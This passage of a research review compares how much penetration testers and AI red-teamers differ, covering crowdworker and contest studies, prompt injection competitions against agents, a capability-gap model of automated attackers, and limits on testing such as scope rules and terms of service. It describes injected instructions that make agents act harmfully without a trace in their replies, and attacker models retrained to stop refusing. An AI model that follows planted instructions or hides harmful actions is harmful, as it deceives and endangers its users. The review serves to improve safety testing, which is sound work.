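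A separate experiment removed another source of variation by giving every participant the source code. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, reports on 30 hired reviewers who examined the same small content management system by hand. No reviewer found all seven known vulnerabilities. Effectiveness was low overall and varied significantly between reviewers. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may have been a greater willingness to report.

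This is the best controlled comparison, because the reviewers worked on one small target with a known set of flaws. It is also the least like penetration testing, because they read code instead of attacking a running system. The same dissertation compared code review with penetration testing on nine versions of a web application and found them complementary.

### Experience, working methods and luck

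Experience may explain some of these differences, but years of work are a poor measure of it. Among the 30 code reviewers, neither experience nor education correlated with effectiveness. One of the freelancers who found nothing claimed more than 20 years in the field and had over 100 positive reviews. In the Stanford-led study, a tester who ran a penetration testing firm and had discovered critical flaws in widely used software made five valid findings, fewer than average.

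The testers' ratings of their own skill matched their results somewhat better. Four of the ten professionals rated their overall hacking skill at 8 out of 10 and averaged 9.75 valid findings, while the other six rated themselves 6 or 7 and averaged 5 (both averages are calculated from the study's tables). The gap could be partly due to chance because the groups are so small, and the higher-rated group includes the tester who had a head start. But it fits Nielsen and Landauer's result that experts in a particular kind of interface found far more of its problems than general usability specialists did, which suggests that skill matters a good deal when it suits the target.

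Experience also guides where testers look. For *Understanding Hackers' Work*, Happe and Cito (2023) interviewed 12 security professionals, mostly from Central Europe, about how they choose what to attack. All 12 drew on experience, and eight described something like intuition. Ten said particular features, such as file uploads, attracted their attention, and 11 mentioned particular technologies, with the programming language PHP a favourite. One said, "I search for vulnerabilities that I have seen and exploited before."

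Such habits save time, but Happe and Cito warn that the habits may be self-reinforcing. Testers find vulnerabilities where they look, take this as confirmation that they are looking in the right places, and never learn what they miss elsewhere. Two equally experienced testers with different histories could then produce quite different reports. This is an inference from interviews in which testers described their work, which did not compare their findings.

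Reliance on tools is another likely cause. In the Stanford-led study, the strongest testers combined automated scans with thorough manual analysis, while the weaker ones relied on scan results without checking them properly. The researchers drew this conclusion from recordings of testers whose results they already knew, so hindsight may have made the pattern look clearer than it was. But the conclusion is consistent with the freelancers' reports and with what Happe and Cito's interviewees said. The interviewees found that no single tool covered a whole testing area, and they often ran several for the same job because each found different things.

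Tools can also make testers more alike. Every web application tester whom Happe and Cito interviewed used Burp Suite to inspect and alter web traffic. A shared tool helps testers find what it displays well and may lead them all to miss the same things.

The AI agents offer a cleaner test of method because Lin and colleagues ran the same model, GPT-5, in three different frameworks. It made six valid findings in ARTEMIS, for a total score of 53, and four in each of the other two, for scores of 39 and 19. The frameworks differed in how long they ran as well as in technique. One stopped in under 20 minutes and another in just under two hours, while ARTEMIS ran for the full ten hours that the researchers scored. Two testers with the same knowledge can therefore get very different results if one of them stops too early.

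Luck accounts for some of the rest. If the ten professionals had been equally good and had found vulnerabilities independently, as in the discovery model, their counts would still have differed by chance, with a variance (a standard measure of spread) no larger than the average count of 6.9. The actual variance was 13.2, so by this rough calculation chance could explain up to about half of it. Excluding the tester who had a head start raises that limit to nearly two thirds.

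Ten testers give only a loose estimate, and vulnerabilities are not always independent. A tester who happens to find one password may get into several systems and report several findings as a result, so chance could explain even more of the spread. Properly separating chance from skill would require having the same testers work on several comparable targets, which none of these studies did.

### Whether certificates or standard methods help

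Buyers of penetration tests have noticed the inconsistency. *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem* (Knowles, Baron and McGarr, 2016) is based on interviews with 54 people, almost all in the UK, including testing providers, clients and the bodies that oversee the industry. Clients had trouble working out what they were buying, because some providers exploited the weaknesses they found and others by default did not. One client described reports as "often basically a Nessus output in PDF format" (Nessus is a widely used vulnerability scanner). Large clients, who tended to have more in-house technical staff, noticed more variation in quality than small ones did.

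The interviews show that the inconsistency also affected paying clients of established firms, which the experiments with students and cheap freelancers could not show. But these are opinions, and providers have an interest in criticising other providers' reports. The interviews also do not measure how many vulnerabilities anyone missed.

Certification is meant to reassure such clients. At the time of the interviews, CREST, the main UK industry body, estimated that candidates for its qualifications needed between 2,500 and 10,000 hours of experience. The American OSCP certificate required passing a practical exam in a virtual lab, while the Certified Ethical Hacker (CEH) used only multiple-choice questions. The interviewees believed that the UK schemes had done much to raise standards. Yet clients often could not tell providers apart, even when some held official approval.

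There is little direct evidence about certified testers. At least nine of the ten professionals in the Stanford-led study listed a certificate, yet their results ranged from 3 to 13 valid findings. Four who listed the OSCP had 3, 3, 7 and 7. Among the freelancers, the two who claimed an OSCP each found one of the planted bugs, while the three who mentioned the CEH found none. A practical exam like the OSCP's may well be the better filter, but the write-up of the experiment doesn't mention any check of the claimed certificates, and a sample of seven people is too small to tell.

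Other arguments for certificates rely on what people think of them. Knowles, Such and colleagues, in *All That Glitters Is Not Gold*, analysed 74 cyber security qualifications and asked 153 people in the industry how effective the various forms of assessment were. Lin and colleagues defend certificates as signs of competence by citing employers' preferences and higher pay. Neither approach measures how many failures certified testers find. A certificate may keep out people who can do little more than run a scanner, but certified testers' results still seem to vary.

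A standard method could act more directly by making testers try the same things, but providers have resisted the idea. None of the 32 providers whom Knowles, Baron and McGarr interviewed followed a single published methodology, and one described the firm's approach as "a combination of everybody's". They wanted freedom to adapt to each client, and some doubted that testers could complete a detailed standard in the time clients would pay for. The researchers accepted much of the providers' reasoning and recommended standardising the start and end of an engagement instead of the test itself.

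The OpenMRS follow-up suggests that following a standard method leads testers to check a wider range of problems but slows them down. Besides the students' free exploration, it included systematic testing, in which testers wrote test cases from a published security standard and then carried them out. Systematic testing found 37 vulnerabilities and exploration found 185. The totals are not a fair comparison, because 63 people explored for three hours each, but exploration also found more per hour, at 2.22 vulnerabilities compared with 0.69. Systematic testing covered nine of the ten categories in a widely used list of web security risks, while exploration covered seven.

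The study did not measure whether two testers following the same standard would agree more. They would at least attempt the same tests, but that does not guarantee that both would recognise the same problems. Braz and colleagues found that a security checklist gave code reviewers no significant benefit beyond the instruction to focus on security, even when the checklist matched the vulnerabilities in the code. A shared checklist could also increase agreement by leading all testers to miss the problems it omits.

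The web testers whom Happe and Cito interviewed combine checklists with exploration. This seems sensible, since the checklist sets a minimum that every tester covers and exploration lets testers use their individual strengths. The interviewees thought checklists worked well for web and mobile applications but were harder to write for connected devices, which vary too much.

Standard reporting could also reduce inconsistency in severity ratings. Three of the Stanford-led study's testers reported a directory service that answered anonymous queries, and they rated the problem informational, medium and high. The researchers rated the medium report low and the other two critical. The tester who chose informational had found that the problem exposed about 27,000 users. A client who relied on that rating would probably have left the problem until last.

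## How much AI red-teamers differ, human and automated

Penetration testers share a profession, but AI red-teaming also draws on crowdworkers, contest entrants and AI models. Of the 228 exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2026, 190 used automated attackers. These testers differ more widely than the ten professionals in the Stanford-led study, but much of the difference comes from how long people kept trying.

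### How unevenly people contribute

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to hold short conversations with Anthropic's chat models and get them to say harmful things. Each worker got a model at random, without knowing which, and could choose how many tasks to do. About 50 workers made about 80 per cent of the 38,961 attacks, or roughly 620 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30.

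These figures count attempts, whether or not they worked. To estimate skill separately, the researchers used a model to score how harmful each reply was, then calculated how far each worker's results differed from the average. Some workers were particularly effective at drawing out harmful replies.

The great majority of workers were recruited through Mechanical Turk and earned a fixed sum for every five conversations. Some of them reused a single fill-in-the-blank template to finish faster, which raised the number of attacks without exploring much of the target. This had less effect on the comparison between models, which was the study's main purpose. The results of that comparison held up when Ganguli and colleagues controlled for the most prolific workers and for differences in skill.

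In a later competition, a small group produced most of the successes as well as most of the attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 464 participants who attacked AI agents by planting instructions in material the agents read, such as emails and web pages. To count, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply. The top 50 participants accounted for about 88 per cent of the 271,588 attempts and about 88 per cent of the 8,648 successes. They averaged about 150 successes each, and everyone else averaged between two and three. If the people with the most attempts were mostly the people with the most successes, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else and led because they made more attempts.

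However, the number of successful attacks a participant submitted is a poor guide to whether they found the most widely useful ones. Dziemian and colleagues searched the successes for families of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios, and found five. The largest family worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine of the 13 models, and one participant submitted every attack in it. Three of the other families also came from one person each. Without those four people, the competition might have recorded a similar number of successes but missed most of its widely applicable attacks. Other participants may have exploited the same weaknesses with attacks worded too differently to be grouped into the same family.

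A contest with fixed tasks gives a clearer view of skill. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest with 11 tasks, most of which involved getting protected information out of an AI system. Of the 217 players who solved at least one task, about 98 per cent solved the easiest, but only 34 per cent solved the last, which needed several steps. The published counts imply that 72 of the 123 players who solved all ten other tasks also solved the last task, compared with only two of the 94 who missed at least one of those ten.

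The strongest players in this contest could therefore do everything the weaker ones could. By contrast, the two penetration testers with the most findings apparently had none in common. The two groups probably differed because the contest organisers told players what to achieve in each task, so nobody had to decide where to look. Testers in an open-ended exercise do have to decide, and a weaker tester who looks somewhere unusual can still add findings.

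Public contests attract people who try a few prompts and leave, so the figures overstate how much hired testers would differ. The Stanford-led study gave paid professionals equal hours on the same university network, but none of these exercises did that with an AI system.

### What a team misses without a particular skill

Persistence matters because most attempts fail. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 400 days of records from Crucible, a practice platform run by their security company, Dreadnode. Its 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges. Only 2 per cent of the attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 49 per cent of the challenges they took on. The median user made 18 attempts in total, the busiest made 37,698, and 41 per cent of users solved nothing. On the hardest challenge, about one attempt in 3,300 succeeded.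 A team that gives up after a few dozen tries would probably report such a target as secure.

Persistence does not make up for a lack of skill in prompting. Crucible users who solved a challenge spent a median of 22 minutes on it, while those who failed spent 42. Practice on easy targets may also prepare testers poorly for hard ones. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on other models, no attack that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker targets, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant. The few attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on the other models. A team that knows only common tricks will miss the failures of better-defended models.

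Subject knowledge helps testers think of attacks and judge the replies. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers asked for instructions for making explosives or illegal drugs, and Ganguli and colleagues were not sure that the workers could assess the answers. A team without a chemist may report a confident but wrong answer as a dangerous failure, or overlook an accurate one because it seems unremarkable. The crowdworkers also made 916 attacks to extract personal information, and some of the addresses the models gave turned out to be invented, so a tester who did not check them would have reported a false leak.

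Testers also tend not to look for harms outside their knowledge. The models had trained partly on code, but the researchers saw no attempt in the nearly 39,000 attacks to make them write malicious software. Anthropic's staff, testing informally, found a class of role-play attacks missing from the crowd's data. The researchers had kept the instructions open-ended to encourage creativity. They suggest that more domain experts might have produced attacks involving code. They also point to OpenAI's testing of DALL·E 2, an image generator, for which OpenAI chose experts by field. Those experts covered copyright and trademarks, which the crowd's attacks did not, although this may be because image generators raise such problems more readily.

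A team with little variety of language or culture will miss harms that its members do not recognise, such as a slur in another language or a stereotype about an unfamiliar group. All of Anthropic's crowdworkers were in the United States, and only one of the 115 who answered a demographic survey identified as Hispanic. The agent competition also had little variety of language. Its organisers used AI models to label the strategies in each attempt and found that only about 1,550 attempts, or 0.6 per cent, relied on switching languages or on non-English text. Of these, 1.9 per cent succeeded, compared with 3.2 per cent of all attempts. The targets may have been resistant to attacks in other languages, or few participants may have known another language well enough to attack in it.

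Personal experience of a harm can be a form of expertise, because people who have faced a stereotype are better placed to recognise a subtle version of it. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from stereotyped groups spent up to 45 minutes each trying to elicit harmful behaviour from a language model. They made 82 attempts, averaging nearly seven exchanges each. Of these, 52 succeeded and another 14 were judged ambiguous, though this does not show that other testers would have missed the same failures. The participants also rated the effort as high.

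Professional teams can have the same gaps. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. They found that subtle risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after release. The interviewees were aged 20 to 35, only two were women, and more than half had less than a year's red-teaming experience. The researchers recruited partly by referral, so the group may not be typical of the industry. But a team with that profile would probably struggle to anticipate how a chatbot might mislead an elderly patient or a child.

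Security engineering becomes important once an AI system can read documents and use tools. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which nearly 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts to attack agents built from 22 AI models. Attacks typed into the chat succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time, compared with 27.1 per cent for attacks planted in other material the agent read. For attacks meant to trigger a forbidden action, the figures were 4.2 and 36.8 per cent. This is not a controlled comparison, because participants chose their own methods and the two kinds of attack were not matched by scenario. Still, testers who know how to talk to a chatbot but not how data reaches it could easily miss the more successful kind of attack. Experience with one kind of agent also may not carry over to another. Dziemian and colleagues found that the best strategies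 against coding agents were mostly different from the best ones against other agents.

### When the target is more capable than the tester

The same tester can be strong against one target and weak against another. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) studied this with automated attackers, which allowed the researchers to vary the attacker and the target independently. They retrained 22 language models not to refuse the work, used them as attackers, and tested more than 600 pairings with 29 target models. In each pairing, the attacker used published methods that imitate human tactics to try to get the target to comply with 50 harmful requests. The attacker had up to 25 attempts at each request, and a separate model judged the replies.

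The researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. An attacker's average success rose roughly linearly with its score. The best success rate any attacker achieved against a target fell slowly as the target's score approached the strongest attacker's, then quickly once the target scored higher.

Panfilov and colleagues described the relationship with a capability gap. If a is the attacker's score and t the target's, both as fractions, then

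gap = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so moving from 95 to 98 per cent counts for more than moving from 60 to 63. The median curve across most of the targets was

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

The success rate here is the share of requests for which at least one attempt worked, using the best method for that pairing. To forecast how well people would do, the researchers assumed a human attacker with a score of 89.8 per cent. Putting that into the formula gives these predictions:

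| Target's score | Predicted success rate of the human attacker |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% (equal to the human) | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2% |

Suppose a company gives the same team the same number of attempts on two versions of a model, one scoring 80 per cent and its successor 95. The team's success rate would fall from 64 to 11 per cent with no loss of skill. The new version would be harder to attack for everyone who had not improved, which is a real gain in safety against today's attackers. But an attacker scoring about 97.7 per cent would still succeed 64 per cent of the time. In the discovery model, a growing gap lowers the tester's discovery rate for many failures at once, much as a shorter time box would.

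The gap can also move the other way after release. A deployed model may stay the same for months while more capable attackers become available, so old test results gradually lose value. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems whenever someone releases a substantially stronger open model, which attackers can retrain to remove its refusals.

The type of capability also seems to matter. Attackers' success correlated most strongly with their scores in social-science subjects and less strongly with their scores in science and engineering. The researchers speculate that effective attackers rely on psychological insight and persuasion. But capable models tend to do well in every subject, so all the correlations were high and the difference is only suggestive.

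The forecast for people depends on several doubtful assumptions. An exam score is an indirect measure of skill at attacking, and the researchers assumed the figure of 89.8 per cent for a human red-teamer rather than testing one. People also apply what they learn from one attack to the next, which the automated methods in the study did not do. Four early Llama models from Meta were much harder to attack than their scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training, and the researchers left them out of some of the fits. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

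The target model's capability seems to matter less in competitions with human attackers. Across the 13 models in the 2025 agent competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attack success rates fell only slightly as scores on a difficult science exam rose, and the correlation (−0.31) could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 per cent against Kimi. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also found little consistent relationship. GPT-4.5, for example, was much larger and more capable than GPT-4o but not proportionally harder to attack.

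These results are compatible with the capability-gap study. Its targets ranged from a model with about a billion parameters to OpenAI's o3, whereas the competitions used mostly advanced models, and a broad trend is hard to see in a narrow range. Between models of similar capability, differences in safety training probably matter more. The curve is therefore useful for predicting how results will change as targets improve over several generations, but not how a particular model will do.

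### People and automated attackers on the same targets

One response to the widening gap is to use automated attackers that improve along with the targets. Whether they already outperform people depends on the people and the test conditions.

On Crucible, users who automated at least part of their attack on a challenge solved it 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 47.6 per cent for those who worked only by hand. The platform is a realistic setting with a large sample, but its users chose their own methods, and those who could write an attack program were probably more skilled already. The classification of methods also favoured automation. Mulla and colleagues began by labelling sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so people who gave up quickly lowered the manual success rate.

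Users who combined manual and automated sessions succeeded less often (63.1 per cent) than those who only automated (76.9 per cent). Human involvement did not necessarily cause the gap, because people may well switch methods when their first approach to a challenge fails, which would leave the harder challenges in the mixed group. Manual attackers were also often about five times faster when they succeeded.

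*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) offers a fairer comparison. The researchers tested published defences for language models with an automated attacker, which used a language model to write attacks, scored the results and revised the most promising ones, with a limit of 800 queries to the target. They also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both faced, and the automated attacker succeeded in 69 per cent of them.

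This compares one automated run with a crowd, because up to several hundred people attempted each scenario. Only three individuals attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75 per cent, about two more scenarios than the automated attacker, and the other two did worse than it did. Nasr and colleagues note that people's effort varied between scenarios, and that several independent runs would probably have improved the automated result. The individual scores are more relevant to a company choosing whom to hire, while the crowd's score is more relevant to a company about to release a system to the public, since anyone may attack the system and one success can be enough.

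*GPT-Red* reports that OpenAI's automated attacker outperformed human red-teamers on the same scenarios. The researchers took these scenarios from the 2025 agent competition, removed the human-written attacks and had the automated attacker write new ones. It also succeeded more often than GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model given the same job. In a separate test on a coding agent, GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy tasks, so specialised training seems to help mainly on the hard ones. Panfilov and colleagues had warned that such training might make an attacker stronger than its exam scores suggest.

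However, the people in that comparison could not revise their attacks, and the automated attacker did not have to invent the scenarios. Competition organisers had already chosen the agent's task, where the attacker could insert text and what counted as harm. An automated attacker that wins under these conditions is very good at exploiting a given opening, but we learn little about whether it would find one itself.

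### Volume, repeatability and shared blind spots

Automated attackers can produce far more attacks than people can, at any hour and without getting bored or distressed. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which presents an automated attacker for AI agents, reports that the attacker's first 500 successful attacks included all nine kinds of risk and all 12 strategies on its designers' list. A developer can also run the same attacker with the same budget on every new version of a system. Human teams change members and learn between exercises, so their results are harder to compare over time.

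*AutoRedClaw* pairs nine risks with 12 strategies, which gives 108 possible combinations, and its attacks planted in an agent's surroundings had covered just over 65 of them at that point. More attacks gradually fill in the rest, but they do not reveal a tenth kind of risk that the designers never considered. People's assumptions therefore still shape an automated exercise, and running a hundred copies of the attacker does not change this, because they all work from the same list.

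Copies of one model can also share a blind spot that comes from the model itself. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 attempts by AI models to break into the same computer system. Gemini Flash-Lite was the most reliable, succeeding completely in 85 per cent of its runs, but it never reused a password found in one service to get into another. More runs would probably not have changed this. GPT-4o-mini succeeded completely in only 56 per cent of its runs, but took 98 different routes in 100 runs.

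*Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) found a similar trade-off in attacks on an AI agent. One heavily optimised attacker found five real attacks in 180 seconds, all of which made the agent write data it should not have. Three copies of a simpler attacker, with 60 seconds each, found three real attacks of two types, and three simple attackers with different strategies found two real attacks of different types. A single simple attacker found none in 180 seconds. The numbers are far too small to rank these arrangements, and chance alone can produce some variety, since even the three identical copies found two types of attack.

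People and automated attackers can partly compensate for what the other misses. In their review of earlier work, Panfilov and colleagues note that people often fail to discover the unnatural strings of text that algorithms find with access to a model's internals. People have also discovered some strategies that automated systems do not naturally produce, such as spreading an attack over several turns of conversation, and these work on many models once found. Organisers can add such strategies to an automated attacker and easily repeat them on every new version, but they still need people to discover them, and the agent competition suggests that such people are rare.

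## What the scope excludes and how the instructions steer testers

The rules of an exercise can prevent even the best tester from finding a failure. Some rules put a component off limits, as the bank's rules did with its account-lookup software. Others exclude a kind of harm, forbid a technique, withhold access to the system's internals or restrict testers' conduct. In the discovery model, a failure that the rules put entirely out of reach has no chance of being found, however large the team. Many limits only slow testers down. A tester who cannot see inside a model, for example, may still find a failure by trial and error. Such a limit acts like a lower discovery rate, and extra time can partly make up for it.

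Instructions can also bias the search without forbidding anything, because testers tend to spend their time on whatever the instructions mention.

### Limits on the Pentagon's red teams

The US military has recorded such limits. The Pentagon's office for operational testing, DOT&E, pays for red teams to attack military networks, mostly during training exercises. In fiscal 2021, it compared these teams' abilities with intelligence agencies' reports on advanced attackers. According to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program*, the most frequent gaps were too little time on the network, limited toolsets, deficient tactics and techniques, unrealistic rules of engagement, and no plan for a complete campaign. The office gave no counts, so the list does not show how much each gap mattered.

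Exercise commanders rarely let red teams cause the disruption that a real attacker would, because it could spoil the rest of the training. DOT&E warned that this gave troops and leaders a "false sense of confidence". Under such a rule, testers can still find a way into a network, but they can't show what would happen next, including whether the defenders would notice the attack and be able to carry on with their mission.

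Contracts imposed a harder limit on the Pentagon, which was storing highly sensitive, classified data in commercial clouds but could not independently test the vendors' infrastructure. Several contractors had offered joint assessments with their own red teams, which DOT&E welcomed as a first step but did not consider equivalent to independent testing. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E still reported limited access to proprietary cloud infrastructure.

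DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a programme that had grown to more than 70 assessments, from 45 in fiscal 2021, but still faced some of the same limits. Commands remained cautious about simulated attacks that could disrupt training, though they continued to allow controlled, low-impact ones. DOT&E was trying to widen the range of approved attacks, give the teams cloud-based and AI-enhanced tools, and get faster approval for work on sensitive networks. The report's chapter on cyber assessments does not discuss the cloud contracts, so it is unclear whether that barrier remains. The chapter warns that shared cloud infrastructure concentrates the risks of several missions in one place, which would make an untested cloud more worrying.

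### Testing the chat window without the tools

AI exercises often leave out components too. A deployed AI system may read documents, search the web and operate other software, but testers may get only a chat window. In their 2026 review of 228 exercises and methods, Feffer and colleagues found that human testers typically attacked systems that could not act on their own, by typing prompts into an interface. Automated attackers targeted a wider range of systems and usually connected to them directly through software.

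The omission can be large. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a competition in which attacks planted in material that an agent read succeeded nearly five times as often as attacks typed into the chat. Testers with only a chat window could not have tried the planted attacks.

Smaller omissions are easy to overlook. In a Google exercise described in *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), 225 people tried to make a language model break the company's content rules, but they could not upload documents for the model to read, although users of many real systems can. The researchers mention this as one possible reason why the testers' conversations differed from those in which real users had complained about a model.

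### Harms that nobody put on the list

That comparison is the best available evidence on which harms red-teamers overlook. Weidinger and colleagues took conversations from their own exercise, from Anthropic's crowdwork and from the DEF CON event, along with real conversations that users had flagged because the model behaved badly. They sampled up to 4,000 from each source, used software to place conversations with similar content close together, and divided the result into 20 groups. These are the shares of each source in five of the groups, calculated from the published counts:

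| Theme | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 30.1% |
| Image analysis and software | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% | 13.5% |
| Help with malicious acts | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Gender and race bias | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% | 2.1% |
| Personal and financial data | 3.2% | 12.7% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

The two themes that make up over 40 per cent of the users' complaints barely appear in any of the three exercises. Some of this gap may arise because users also flag answers that are merely wrong or unhelpful, such as clumsy computer code, which red-team exercises are not set up to find. The flagged conversations also involved a different system from some of the red-team data, and differences in writing style may have affected how the conversations were grouped into themes. The figures therefore do not show that 40 per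 cent of serious failures went untested, but they do show that three teams, working separately, paid almost no attention to ordinary requests for advice, where a bad answer about money or medicine could do real harm.

This gap would be difficult to notice from inside any one exercise. The DEF CON testers produced hundreds of conversations about passwords and personal data, and Anthropic's testers produced hundreds about crime. Either set would look thorough to someone who had not considered that advice can cause harm.

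### Rules on technique and access to the model's internals

Some rules that seem procedural exclude whole types of attack. Feffer and colleagues reproduce the instructions for a 2021 exercise at Meta, in which testers tried to get a chatbot to use offensive language. Testers could not use swear words or send messages longer than 30 words. The word limit rules out elaborate role-plays and long documents with hidden instructions. Anthropic's crowdworkers could not cover several topics in one conversation. In another exercise, submissions that took more than a set number of turns scored zero, which discourages gradual attacks over many turns, even though these work on many models.

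Organisers may have had practical reasons for these rules, since short conversations on a single topic are easier to judge and compare. But a reader who sees only that testers "tried to make the chatbot offensive" would not guess that the rules excluded long prompts.

Limited access has a less predictable effect. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Stephen Casper and others for the view that rigorous testing requires deep access to a model, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Casper's group argues that "black-box" access, meaning the ability to send prompts and read the replies, is not enough for a rigorous audit. Researchers often want the scores a model assigns to possible next words, a version from before its safety training, and a copy that will not change during the study.

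In an example from Longpre and colleagues, black-box testers cannot tell why a commercial chatbot did not answer a dangerous question. A filter may have caught the question, the model may have declined, or the interface may have cut off the reply. If only the filter prevented the answer, a business that connects to the same model without that filter could get the dangerous answer, and the test would not have revealed this risk.

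A reasonable argument for testing without internals is that most attackers do not have them either. The bank's customers can only type into the chat window, so a tester who does the same shows realistically what they could achieve. But attackers collectively have far more time than a team working for three days. Access to internals helps testers make up for some of that difference, for instance by letting them use algorithms to search for the unnatural strings of text that people seldom discover. If a developer releases a model for anyone to download, attackers have the internals too, so a black-box test would underestimate what they could do.

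### When terms of service keep testers away

A company's terms of service can limit testing by people who never agreed rules of engagement with it. Longpre and colleagues found that, as of early 2024, the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and other developers prohibited much of what red-teamers do, such as getting round a model's safety guardrails. A company could close the account of a researcher who broke its terms, or take legal action. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often.

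In one case, the artist Reid Southen, one of the paper's 23 authors, investigated whether Midjourney's image generator reproduced other people's work, and Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. He lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and blocks on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. In its terms, Midjourney told users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

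Such threats can change which failures researchers look for and how many researchers take part. Longpre and colleagues report that some choose milder attacks, or test text instead of more provocative images, because they are unsure how a company will react. Much of the research concentrated on OpenAI's widely used models and on Meta's Llama 2, which researchers could download and attack on their own computers without risking an account. A product may therefore have few published failures because it is safe or because its owner frightened testers away.

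The evidence for these effects comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, who want companies to change their policies. They acknowledge that their sample includes only people who went ahead with safety research. It leaves out anyone the terms deterred completely, so it may understate the problem even if the participants had reason to stress it.

A 2026 study by Feffer and colleagues suggests that this obstacle remains. The researchers emailed several companies for permission to attack their closed models, received no replies, and left those models out. They had authorised access to one advanced commercial model, but their main results come from five open-weight models. Even some open models had terms that prohibited the experiment.

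Longpre and colleagues propose that companies offer researchers two safe harbours. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow the company's policy for reporting vulnerabilities. The technical safe harbour is a promise to try not to suspend their accounts, and to offer an independent appeal if the company does. Several developers already protected researchers who looked for conventional security flaws, but generally not those who looked for jailbreaks or hateful output. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its protection to academic research on model safety, though the exact limits remained unclear.

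Criminals could pose as researchers. The legal promise handles this fairly well because it depends on what people did. Someone who kept private data or published a dangerous method without reporting it would lose the protection. The technical promise is harder to keep because a company has to decide whether to block an account while the harmful requests are still arriving. Longpre's group suggests letting universities and non-profit organisations approve researchers and take responsibility for any misuse through the researchers' accounts. That seems workable for academics, but less so for an independent artist like Southen, unless one of those organisations agrees to vouch for him.

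### Why organisers set limits

Many limits protect people from the test itself. A tester who deletes hospital records to prove that an attacker could do it has caused the harm the hospital wanted to avoid. Privacy rules have a similar purpose. The model commitments drafted by Longpre and colleagues require testers who come across someone else's data to stop, report the flaw immediately and delete any copies. The tester may then never learn how much more data the flaw exposes, but continuing would mean reading strangers' private information.

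The law restricts testers even when a company permits the testing. In some places, using a model to generate certain images is a crime whatever the purpose, and a developer's promise not to sue gives no protection against prosecution. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to issue guidance or, where necessary, create legal exemptions. Money and staff are limited too. DOT&E described its red teams as "stretched thin", and AI companies had assigned few people to review researchers' applications for access. Reading the results can also be distressing. In the 2026 instruction study, researchers read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm while checking the models' replies.

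Organisers can often keep the protection and lose less information. In the test of the university network, Lin and colleagues banned destructive actions but told testers to document any that were feasible, so the testers could still warn of an attack without proving it would work. DOT&E uses isolated test networks to examine threats too risky to test on operational ones. The bank could do the same by giving testers a copy of its account-lookup software filled with invented customers. The copy may not match the live system exactly, but testers would find more than they would under a ban. Contracts and criminal law are harder to work around, because a tester cannot lawfully copy a vendor's cloud or avoid a law by moving the test to another computer.

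### An experiment that changed only the instructions

Two exercises with the same limits can still steer testers differently through their instructions. Feffer and colleagues identified 13 ways in which instructions varied across the 228 exercises and methods, including how narrowly they defined the risk, whether they gave examples, what they forbade and how they motivated people. Anthropic told its crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly", while other organisers named one area of risk and broke it into subcategories. Instructions for people often set boundaries, while those for AI attackers often told them to disregard ethical and legal constraints, since a model with safety training might otherwise refuse the work.

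The researchers then ran an experiment with AI attackers. They took five sets of instructions that organisations had written for human testers, including Anthropic's crowdworkers and the professionals in the university network test. An AI model rewrote each set for three areas of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. For physical harm, the least detailed versions mentioned physical harm in general, the next mentioned loss of life, and the most detailed added the example of instructions for making ricin, a poison.

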